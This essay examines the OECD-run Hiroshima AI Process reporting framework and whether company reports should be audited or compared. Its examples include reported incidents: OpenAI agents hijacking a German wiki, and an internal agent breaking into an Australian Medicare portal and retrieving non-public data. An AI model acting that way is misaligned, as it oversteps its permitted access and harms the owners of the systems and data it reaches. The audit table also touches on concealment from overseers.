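# Should Hiroshima AI Process company reports be independently verified and compared, or only published?

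## What is the Hiroshima reporting framework, and what does the OECD check?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It has produced guiding principles, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and a reporting framework. The framework is a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they carry out the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic and social policy, has run the questionnaire since February 2025. It publishes the answers in full but does not score them or check whether they are true.

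Some people who follow the scheme want an independent party to check the reports, and some want the companies to be compared or even ranked. People often make both demands together, but a person can support either one alone.

### From the summit to the questionnaire

The G7's digital ministers adopted the principles and the Code of Conduct in December 2023, and the leaders then endorsed them, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The voluntary code lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks across a system's life, reporting publicly, marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it, and helping to develop technical standards.

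That left open how anyone would know whether companies were following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's voluntary application. The British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the request to the Trento Declaration of 15 March, which the leaders backed in their Apulia communiqué. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and specialist AI compliance and auditing firms.

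A task force of 17 organisations advised on the questions. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 14 companies or parts of companies among them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The other three are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory (LNE) and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk and the only civil-society group on the list. Most members were therefore the kind of organisation that would later have to answer the questions, although the OECD also took input from governments and academics.

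The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The questions, before and after May 2026

The first-round form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

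1. how the organisation finds and evaluates risks
2. how it manages those risks and keeps information secure
3. what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
4. internal governance, openness and the handling of incidents
5. content authentication and provenance (ways to show where a piece of content came from)
6. spending and research on AI safety and on reducing risks to society
7. work that serves human and global interests

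Almost all answers were free text, with no page limit. An organisation could write about one model or its practices as a whole, and decide how much technical detail to give.

Any organisation may take part if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that has since partnered with the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. The scheme is now explicitly open to deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems built by others.

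Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The OECD (2026) had refined it through a pilot in seven countries, with small and medium-sized businesses especially in mind. Respondents now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and the form notes which roles each question suits. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy. The form now has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but 29 of them have lettered follow-ups, so it has shrunk less than the drop suggests.

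The most important change for comparing reports is the mix of tick-boxes and free text. In 2025, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails) appeared as an example inside an open question about testing. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the question on finding risks has 18 boxes, including separate ones for internal and independent third-party red-teaming. A respondent who ticks the third-party box must also say whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. A free-text question follows about who decides whether to deploy a system and what evidence they need. Readers can now count how many organisations claim outside testing, which in 2025 meant reading every report and interpreting the prose.

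### What happens to a submission

To begin the process, the organisation must declare that everything it has written is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time. In the first-round form, this declaration was a single tick-box after the last question.

The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, then checks that the submitting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links and other supporting materials open. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions." A report can therefore pass these checks even if it describes a safety team that does not exist.

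The OECD then publishes the full report on its website under the organisation's name. It may also request supporting information, which is not made public, and "complementary submissions" between the yearly reports. The power to request supporting information is the closest the scheme comes to a power to gather evidence. The rules do not specify what would prompt a request, or what the Secretariat would do with the material, given that it does not assess substance.

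An organisation that has committed to the code and completed the questionnaire also joins the list of participants under the HAIP brand. The OECD displays participants' names and logos with their reports. It states that listing an organisation does not mean that the OECD endorses its practices or systems, or certifies that it complies with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on any of four grounds:

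- The organisation turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission.
- It has acted out of line with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last ground concerns truth, and since the Secretariat does not look for false statements, somebody else would normally have to find them.

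The OECD set the same checks and the same four grounds for the first round and kept them in the 2.0 revision. If anything, it now disclaims responsibility more bluntly. As late as March 2026, it told readers only that organisations were responsible for the accuracy of their submissions. In the disclaimer beside the published reports, the OECD now says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publication, and that the submitting organisations are "solely responsible" for that content.

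### Who has reported, and who has not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and its *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them by name. Six more arrived over the rest of the year, bringing the first round to 25. Organisations submitted 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, and the OECD had published another four by the end of November. Reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will feed into the OECD's next analytical study, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

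Of the 25 first-round reporters, 16 have reported again, counting Google. One American entry from 2026 shows no company name in its text, but it is very probably Google's, because the entry for Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the same gap. For the better-known developers, the position at 30 November 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | First round (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
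|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Very probably reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| SoftBank | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| AI21 Labs | Reported | No report |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
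| xAI | No report | No report |

Meta and Mistral AI have not reported, which is odd because both sat on the task force that advised on the questions. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 task-force members reported in the first round. Of the rest, only OpenText has done so since. No Chinese developer appears in either round, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI.

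Pledges have not reliably predicted which organisations report. By the launch in May, more than 50 organisations had promised a version 2.0 report, but only about 20 of them had delivered one six months later. Anthropic, which had not pledged, also reported. The nine first-round reporters that have not returned, including Amazon and SoftBank, have gone more than a year without a new report, which is one of the grounds for removal from the brand page. Their old reports are still in the public list.

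The mix of reporting organisations has also changed. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports from the summer of 2026 are French, after a launch under France's G7 presidency. One is from RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both rounds. The OECD wanted this variety when it widened the scheme beyond large model developers, but OpenAI's answers are now listed alongside those of organisations with nothing comparable to test.

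### One sentence, handled five ways

As a hypothetical example, a company might answer the report's questionnaire with "we red-team every model before release."

The OECD publishes a company's statements on its website under the company's name. Readers learn that the company is willing to make these statements publicly and attest to them, but not whether they are true. An employee or journalist who knows that a statement is false then has a definite claim to contradict.

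Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether its claim is true. The check can be light, such as looking for a published test report for each model the company has released. An audit is a more demanding form of verification in which an independent party examines evidence, including non-public evidence, against stated criteria. Here the auditor might read test records and compare their dates with the release dates. The criteria would have to define red-teaming and specify whether a minor update counts as a new model. The auditor might then report that the claim held for nine of eleven releases, which would be useful but would not show customers whether a rival does more.

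Benchmarking compares a company's practice with that of similar organisations, without necessarily giving a score. It might show, for example, that eight of ten large developers say they red-team every model, and that five of those eight use outside testers. Such results don't mean much without comparability, which requires the companies' answers to describe the same thing in the same terms. One company might use "red-teaming" to mean a month of attacks by outside specialists, and another an afternoon's work by its own staff, yet both could truthfully say that they red-team every model.

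Scoring marks a company's answer against set criteria. An answer might get three points out of five, for example, because the company used no outside testers. Ranking orders companies by their marks, so this company might come fourth out of ten. For both, someone has to decide what good practice is and how much weight to give each part.

Anyone can score the published reports without verifying them, though this risks rewarding the best-written report. Auditors could also check each company separately without comparing it with the others. Someone who distrusts rankings may therefore still want audits, while a good comparison of what the companies say may satisfy someone who thinks audits are too expensive. Some companies that reported in 2025 told researchers at the University of Tokyo that they objected to ranking or scoring.

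The OECD has intended the reports to be comparable from the start. When it announced the pilot, the OECD (2024) said that the finished framework would "facilitate transparency and comparability" of measures against risk. At the launch, the OECD (2025) said that companies would now be able to provide "comparable information", and the OECD (2026) repeated the phrase when it released version 2.0. In *Governing agentic AI*, OECD staff describe the new questions on agents as "a structured basis for comparing" what organisations report. Critics who say that readers cannot compare the reports are therefore holding the scheme to its own goal, and much of that dispute is about whether version 2.0 has met it. The OECD has not promised scores or ranks.

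The OECD has ruled out verification in writing in both versions of the framework. Supporters of verification can cite one early text, the OECD's 2024 announcement, which called the pilot a first step towards "a robust monitoring mechanism" for the code. They can fairly ask how robust monitoring can be when nobody checks the answers.

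## How much can a reader learn from the published reports?

The published reports give readers a fair picture of the safety practices AI companies describe, but little evidence of how well any one company carries them out.

The OECD made the first attempt to draw general lessons from the published reports. In September 2025, its paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito) summarised 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven headings. Amazon's report came out in October, too late to be included. The OECD called the results preliminary, and they show only what companies reported.

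OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten findings from the analysis. These bear most on what the reports reveal:

- Many organisations use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to look for risks, and combine numerical measures with expert judgement.
- Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.
- Larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole, and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.
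- Consumer-facing companies publish model or system cards (documents on a model's abilities, limits and test results). Companies that sell to other businesses disclose mainly through contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted watermarks or other technical ways of marking AI-made content.

The last finding is probably the most reliable, because companies have little reason to understate what they do. The others mostly reflect well on the companies that supplied the information. The summary also uses words such as "many" and "most" instead of counts.

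In its press release, the OECD claimed more than this evidence supports. It said leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD, 2025). But it had only 20 organisations' own accounts of their steps, and an account of a safety test isn't evidence that the system became safer.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

The OECD conceded that "comparability across reports is sometimes limited." It attributed this to a broad definition of advanced AI, which had admitted everyone from the largest developers to small teams working on regional language models.

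A January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues was quite critical of how large developers answered in the first-round reports, despite the study's ties to some of them. The researchers read 24 of the 25 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked in civil society or worked for major developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey is a poor guide to how common any opinion is. Their findings about the reports are more reliable because anyone can check them against the documents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, also donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out.

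The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while OpenAI's had 30 pages and Google's 28, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Anthropic's had 10 pages and a Korean preparatory school's had 14. Length is a poor guide to content, though. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, filed 43 pages and still marked several sections "not applicable."

The differences in scope matter more. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach. One company could therefore answer a question about testing with its general policy, while another answered with the history of a single product. Comparing those answers would tell a reader little about which company tests more.

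About a third of the reports also relied heavily on links. Some companies used links to add detail to their answers, and others used them instead of answering. Companies can rewrite the linked pages at any time, so a reader a year later may not find what the company relied on when it filed.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Bogen and colleagues called even the more detailed answers "high-level and difficult to verify." Most organisations didn't clearly separate measures in place from those they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the work had achieved anything.

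Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions for the lack of detail. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining much. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of training data or stopped a model from revealing it.

The companies' own choices also affected how much detail the reports contain. Bogen and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and refer readers to existing public documents. This fits some companies better than others. In Anthropic's first report, more than 30 of the 39 answers only refer the reader to its website. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote much more, though a good deal of it is general.

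### Three answers about red-teaming

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all had reports online by mid-April 2025, gave very different answers to the first-round question on testing. The table sorts some of their statements by what an outsider could do with them. METR and Apollo, which OpenAI mentions, are independent groups that test AI models.

| Company | Statement | What an outsider can do with it |
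|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on its GPT-4o model before launch | Check it, at least partly, by asking testers |
| OpenAI | METR and Apollo ran tests on its o1 model | Check it with METR and Apollo |
| OpenAI | Its red-teaming processes are "rigorous" | Nothing, because it is too vague to be false |
| OpenAI | Red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically" | Nothing, because it would be true even if none took place |
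| Microsoft | It released PyRIT, a tool for automated red-teaming, in February 2024 | Check it, because the code is public |
| Microsoft | An internal team, independent of product teams, red-teams the models it classes as high-risk | Very little without evidence from inside the company |
| Anthropic | The reader should see a section of its website on risk assessments | Follow the link and start again there |

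OpenAI's report gave outsiders the most to test, because it named a model, gave numbers and identified outside organisations that could contradict it. The report also linked to the GPT-4o system card, but OpenAI wrote that too, so a match between them would only show that the company is consistent.

The most important claim in Microsoft's answer is probably that its red team is independent of the people building the products. The claim is specific enough to be false, but to check it an outsider would need to know who the team reports to and whether it can delay a release. The release date of PyRIT is much easier to check but much less useful. Elsewhere in its report, Microsoft mixed finished and ongoing work, describing improvements made in 2024 and then, under "looking ahead," saying it was integrating more advanced attack methods and planned to improve its evaluators. Microsoft at least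 marked where the plans began, which many organisations did not.

Anthropic (2025) answered the question in one sentence, with a link to a general page on its voluntary commitments. In a 2026 version of that page, *Voluntary commitments*, the company makes at least one definite claim, that it has met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. But the link leads to the current version of the page. Anthropic declared in April 2025 that its answers were accurate at the time, and it is hard to see how that declaration applies to text it has changed since.

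None of the three answers includes results, such as how often the attacks succeeded or whether testing ever delayed a release. Some of this may be in the companies' system cards, but a reader could find it there without the reports.

Readers can more easily hold Anthropic to what its 10-page report says about documenting new models than OpenAI to what its 30-page report says. Anthropic's answer is short but definite: it publishes a system card or an addendum "with each model release." Anyone with a list of Anthropic's models can test that, and a single release without either would disprove it. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" publishes system cards for "new significant releases" that advance capabilities or bring new risks. If a card were missing, OpenAI could reply that the release wasn't significant, or that "typically" doesn't mean "always."

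The companies' answers on incidents are less detailed. All three answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, but the OECD had offered only "yes" or "no" as answers. When asked later about sharing information on incidents with others, OpenAI said that it does so "when appropriate," which leaves the company to decide what is appropriate. Anthropic mostly pointed to its website again, but added that it had signed an information-sharing agreement as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other members could confirm that the agreement exists, but it would be harder for them to confirm that Anthropic shares everything it should.

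### Does version 2.0 help?

The OECD published all three companies' version 2.0 reports on 2 October 2026. The new tick-boxes solve part of the problem, because readers can learn something from a tick even if the text beside it only refers them to a website.

The OECD can also now give counts in place of "many" and "most." In a post of 1 December 2026, OECD staff looked at AI agents, which 26 of the summer's 31 reporting organisations build or deploy. Of the 26:

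- 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from agents.
- 16 describe how they cover agents in managing risk over a system's life.
- 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to.

An agent built on a well-behaved model can still do damage if someone gives it access to the wrong database. Fewer than a third of these organisations describe checking for that kind of problem. One micro-enterprise that does looks at each tool's connections and "what it could do without human action."

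These are counts of reported practices that nobody has confirmed. The true numbers could be lower if organisations exaggerated, or higher if some of the other 18 assess the whole system but did not write about it. The totals also weight every organisation equally, although some run a handful of internal research agents and others have agent features in thousands of product releases. A reader can fairly conclude that most of these organisations do not yet think to mention whole-system assessment.

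Tick-boxes also don't show which risk a measure is meant to address. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including the 100 largest, for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none. Seventy-one reported some measure against AI risk, but companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so an outsider couldn't judge whether it was the right one.

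Saeri and colleagues think version 2.0 of the questionnaire improves on the first, and some of its answer options name areas of risk. But the OECD still doesn't ask companies which risks they face or which risk each measure addresses. The researchers point out that a company could complete the form without naming any of the AI risks it faces.

A company that ticks the box for third-party red-teaming might have hired people to test whether its model gives racist answers, or whether it helps users make a biological weapon. Both tests are worth doing, but a reader worried about weapons learns little from the tick. Readers also can't safely assume that companies cover every serious risk. Among the general-purpose AI developers that Saeri and colleagues studied, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't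 intend. The sample of 200 included only 15 such developers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large.

The study has limits as evidence about the Hiroshima reports. It covers only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers collected most of their documents in January and February 2026, before version 2.0 existed. They criticize the questionnaire, and some companies may have supplied the missing link between risks and measures in their free-text answers, though a reader can't count on finding it there.

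### What publication achieves on its own

A company can benefit from writing a report even if no outsider reads it. To answer the questions, it has to get its engineers, lawyers and executives to agree on who is responsible for what. Several participants told the OECD that this had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication between teams. Bogen and colleagues add that reporting can help a company find gaps and bring scattered policies together.

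This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from organisations that chose to take part in the process and may want to speak well of it. Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations that had submitted reports and asked whether completing the form had helped change internal policy. The answers would be a better test than general praise, but the study does not report how many organisations gave each answer.

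Other companies can also learn from the reports, even if the reports exaggerate a fair amount. Microsoft, for example, explained how it uses one AI model to play a hostile user against the system under test and another to grade the results. It compares the grades with human judgements and adjusts the grader's instructions accordingly. A smaller developer could try this method and see whether it works, so it would gain from the description even if Microsoft used the method less consistently than its report suggests.

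Business customers have more to lose from a false answer because they may choose a supplier based on it, but the reports can still help them. Companies that sell to other businesses have mostly disclosed their practices through contracts. A public report lets a buyer compare suppliers before negotiating, then ask about a vague answer or have a definite one written into the contract. Salesforce, a business software company, argues for reporting from a seller's perspective in OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

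It isn't clear how many buyers use the reports this way. Bogen and colleagues found that about half of their survey respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail, and that deployers and users, who have the most reason to consult the reports, remain largely unfamiliar with it.

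## Should someone independent check that the reports are true?

For the companies that build the most capable AI models, the answer is probably yes. The case is much weaker for a small business or a school, and the OECD is not well placed to do the checking itself. The argument for verification runs roughly like this:

1. Readers rely on the reports.
2. Companies gain reputation from them.
3. Outsiders can't see the practices that the reports describe.
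4. Unchecked reports therefore can't separate careful companies from companies that write well.

### How well the argument holds up

Few people rely on the reports so far, because most of their likely readers barely know about them, but supporters of the scheme want that to change. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. At a January event, transcribed in Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Phil Dawson of the AI insurer Armilla AI said that frameworks like this one help insurers collect information, though he wanted more detail. If reports begin to affect who wins a contract or gets insurance, false answers will do more damage.

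Companies hope that reporting will improve their reputation. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, mostly the people who had drafted the answers. Some wrote for governments, hoping to earn trust and influence regulation, and others wrote for customers, shareholders or the public. Many also valued the internal benefits of reporting, which don't depend on impressing anyone. Still, wanting credit is common enough to give some companies a reason to exaggerate.

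Outsiders also can't see most of the practices. Anyone can check whether a company published a system card, but not whether its safety team can delay a release. Even serious incidents can stay hidden. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the economic concept of adverse selection to the AI market in general. A company that takes safety seriously bears costs that a careless rival avoids, yet the rival can make similar claims. If customers can't tell them apart, they have no reason to pay more for the careful company's product, and the careless company has the advantage.

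A definite claim in a Hiroshima report is worth something even if nobody checks it, because someone who knows the truth could expose a lie. But a company can avoid that risk by staying vague, as many have. Readers can see which companies are willing to be specific, but they can't tell a careful company from a careless one if both are vague.

### The case against checking

Cost is a serious objection for small organisations. Three of the 24 first-round reporters that Bogen and colleagues studied had fewer than ten employees. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that even a limited audit of a leading developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Checking the answers of such a small organisation should cost far less, but any bill or extra paperwork could deter it from taking part in a voluntary scheme. This is a good reason to exempt small organisations, but not OpenAI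 or Google. Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

Companies also have secrets to protect. At the Brookings event, David Weller of Google said that developers couldn't necessarily be fully transparent about proprietary models or about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He wanted companies and experts to compare their work in "more protected venues." This is a good argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against auditing, because an auditor can read a document without publishing it.

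Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" examine confidential information but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work on the company's premises under non-disclosure agreements. The technical tools are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

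Auditors also have few agreed standards for AI safety. How much this matters depends on what they are checking. If a company defines what it means by red-teaming, an auditor can check whether it red-teamed every model without deciding how much red-teaming is enough. The auditor would need a standard to judge whether the testing was adequate.

Checks might also drive away companies that report voluntarily. Nine of the 25 first-round reporters haven't returned, even though nobody checked their answers. Nobody knows how many companies would leave because of checks. The objections that Ema and colleagues heard in Tokyo were to rankings, so they are poor evidence of how companies would react to audits. Companies that stay might write more vaguely, since vague answers are easier to defend. An auditor could discourage this by listing the answers that were too vague to check.

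Finally, the OECD would be an awkward choice of auditor. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director there, told the Brookings audience that its staff mostly do analytical work, and she doubted that countries would agree on what AI governance should look like. Most companies in the scheme are based in OECD member countries, so finding that a large company had filed a false report could cause a diplomatic problem. The OECD could still ask companies to name their auditors, or publish another body's findings.

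### Who is asking for what

Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose whether independent auditors have examined any part of a report and, if so, who they were, when they did the work and what they found. They don't say that every company must have an audit. A company that had never had one could meet the request by saying so.

Ema and colleagues call checking the accuracy of disclosures "a fundamental prerequisite," which is stronger language than Bogen and colleagues use. But they suggest handling external audits through frameworks separate from the Hiroshima one, which they want to keep as a way of giving companies credit for openness. In a set of slides for a meeting of national AI safety institutes, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, divide responsibility for honest reports among three groups:

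- **Expert bodies**, such as the AI safety institutes, the OECD and the UN, would help companies write accurate reports and advise them before and after they submit.
- **Government agencies, other authorities and courts** would act against unfair or deceptive practices.
- **Civil society, the market, journalists and academics** would detect and deter false claims, and help the public understand the reports.

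This division is sensible, but nobody in the scheme would routinely compare a finished report with the company's internal records. It isn't the advisers' job to look for false claims by their clients, and authorities and courts usually need some reason for suspicion before they act. Journalists and academics are supposed to look for false claims, but they mostly have to work from public information. Ema and colleagues have separate audits in mind that could make that comparison, but they don't say who would run them.

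In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group, asked the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, but it did not ask for audits of the company reports. Its statement, quoted in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, welcomed the first reports as a "meaningful step" towards accountability but said that voluntary commitments would not protect human rights. CAIDP wants the law to prohibit AI that violates human rights and to require the shutdown of systems that evade human control.

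None of the panellists at the Brookings event called for audits either, although Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings had just presented the recommendation on them. Keita Azuma of Japan's AI Safety Institute asked for clearer definitions. Amanda Craig of Microsoft wanted the industry to agree on terminology and good practice, and a speaker from a US-India business forum suggested that governments favour participants when awarding contracts. Plonk said the OECD hoped to link the reports to its database of AI incidents in the press, which would at least let readers compare a company's claims with its known failures. Microsoft and Google had both filed reports and the OECD runs the scheme, so it isn't surprising that their speakers didn't ask for audits.

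### What the present rules can catch

Companies currently attest to their own reports under threat of removal from the brand page, which is the weakest form of checking. It works only if an outsider exposes a problem, and a case from Australia suggests that even exposure may not be enough when the original answer was vague.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

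| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

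OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

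In its 2025 Hiroshima report, OpenAI had said it shares information on incidents with others "when appropriate." It's hard to show that the company went against that answer, because the phrase sets no deadline and doesn't mention affected governments. OpenAI also says it didn't discover the breach until mid-August, so only about four weeks of the delay came after it knew. Its later regret suggests that earlier notice would have been appropriate, but doesn't show that its 2025 answer was untrue at the time.

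The delisting rule could apply in principle, since it covers conduct as well as false statements, but the wording of OpenAI's report gives the OECD little basis for judging the company's conduct. If OpenAI had promised in its report to notify affected organisations within a week of discovering a breach, the same events would clearly have broken that promise.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked the OECD to use this rule against OpenAI or any other company. The OECD lists the grounds for removal in its guidance but doesn't explain how to complain or say that it would announce a complaint. The incident did not keep OpenAI out of the scheme. The OECD published the company's new report on 2 October, about three weeks after the email.

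An auditor who read OpenAI's internal policy in 2025 could have asked who decides when notice is "appropriate" and how quickly they must act. If the company had no good answer, readers could have learned that before the breach, even though the auditor could not have predicted it.

### Naming auditors and asking for evidence

The disclosure that Bogen and colleagues recommend would improve on attestation with little extra work. It would show readers which claims no one outside the company has checked, and a named auditor could object if a company misrepresented the audit's findings. But it would add nothing where no audit existed, and companies might commission narrow audits of what they do well.

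Readers would also need to know what each audit covered. Dawson said that more than 200 companies had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, and that Armilla asks about certification when companies apply for insurance. A certificate shows that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI, but not that the company red-teams every model.

Spot checks would go further, and the OECD can already request non-public supporting information. Each year it could pick some reports at random and ask for the evidence behind one or two answers. A company that claimed to red-team every model might have to produce the test records for its last three releases. The checks could expose plans that a company had described as finished work, and the chance of being picked might make all companies more careful.

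Spot checks would miss problems in the answers nobody picked, and a determined company could supply misleading records. The OECD would also have to drop its rule against assessing substance, or pass the evidence to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. Spot checks are still probably the best option for smaller organisations, because most of them would have no extra work in a given year.

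### How much a full audit could establish

Audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
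| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more, with deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the areas sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
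| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

To check the claim "we red-team every model before release," an AAL-1 auditor could test one model and read the company's account of its red-teaming. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the tests and compare the release records with staff accounts. Only an AAL-3 auditor could be fairly confident that the company wasn't hiding a major model it hadn't red-teamed.

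Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They guess that AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment, and that the top two levels might be possible in 2027. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo, so they have some interest in demand for audits. However, Brundage and colleagues do say openly what the cheaper audits would miss.

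An outside reviewer can check whether a company's report supports its claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review, and METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

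Someone with only the public report could not have tested the claim in the same way. Still, METR's reviews were narrower than an audit of a whole company, and they covered a much more detailed document than a Hiroshima report. Anthropic also agreed to take part, but a company with more to hide could refuse or control what the reviewer saw.

### Checks backed by law

A regulator can deal with refusals. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false or misleading information in response to a request.

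These powers could expose things that a company would never show a voluntary auditor. But the Commission uses them to enforce the Act, not to check Hiroshima reports, although the Act and the reports overlap. In OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 cover matters that are also in the EU rules. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

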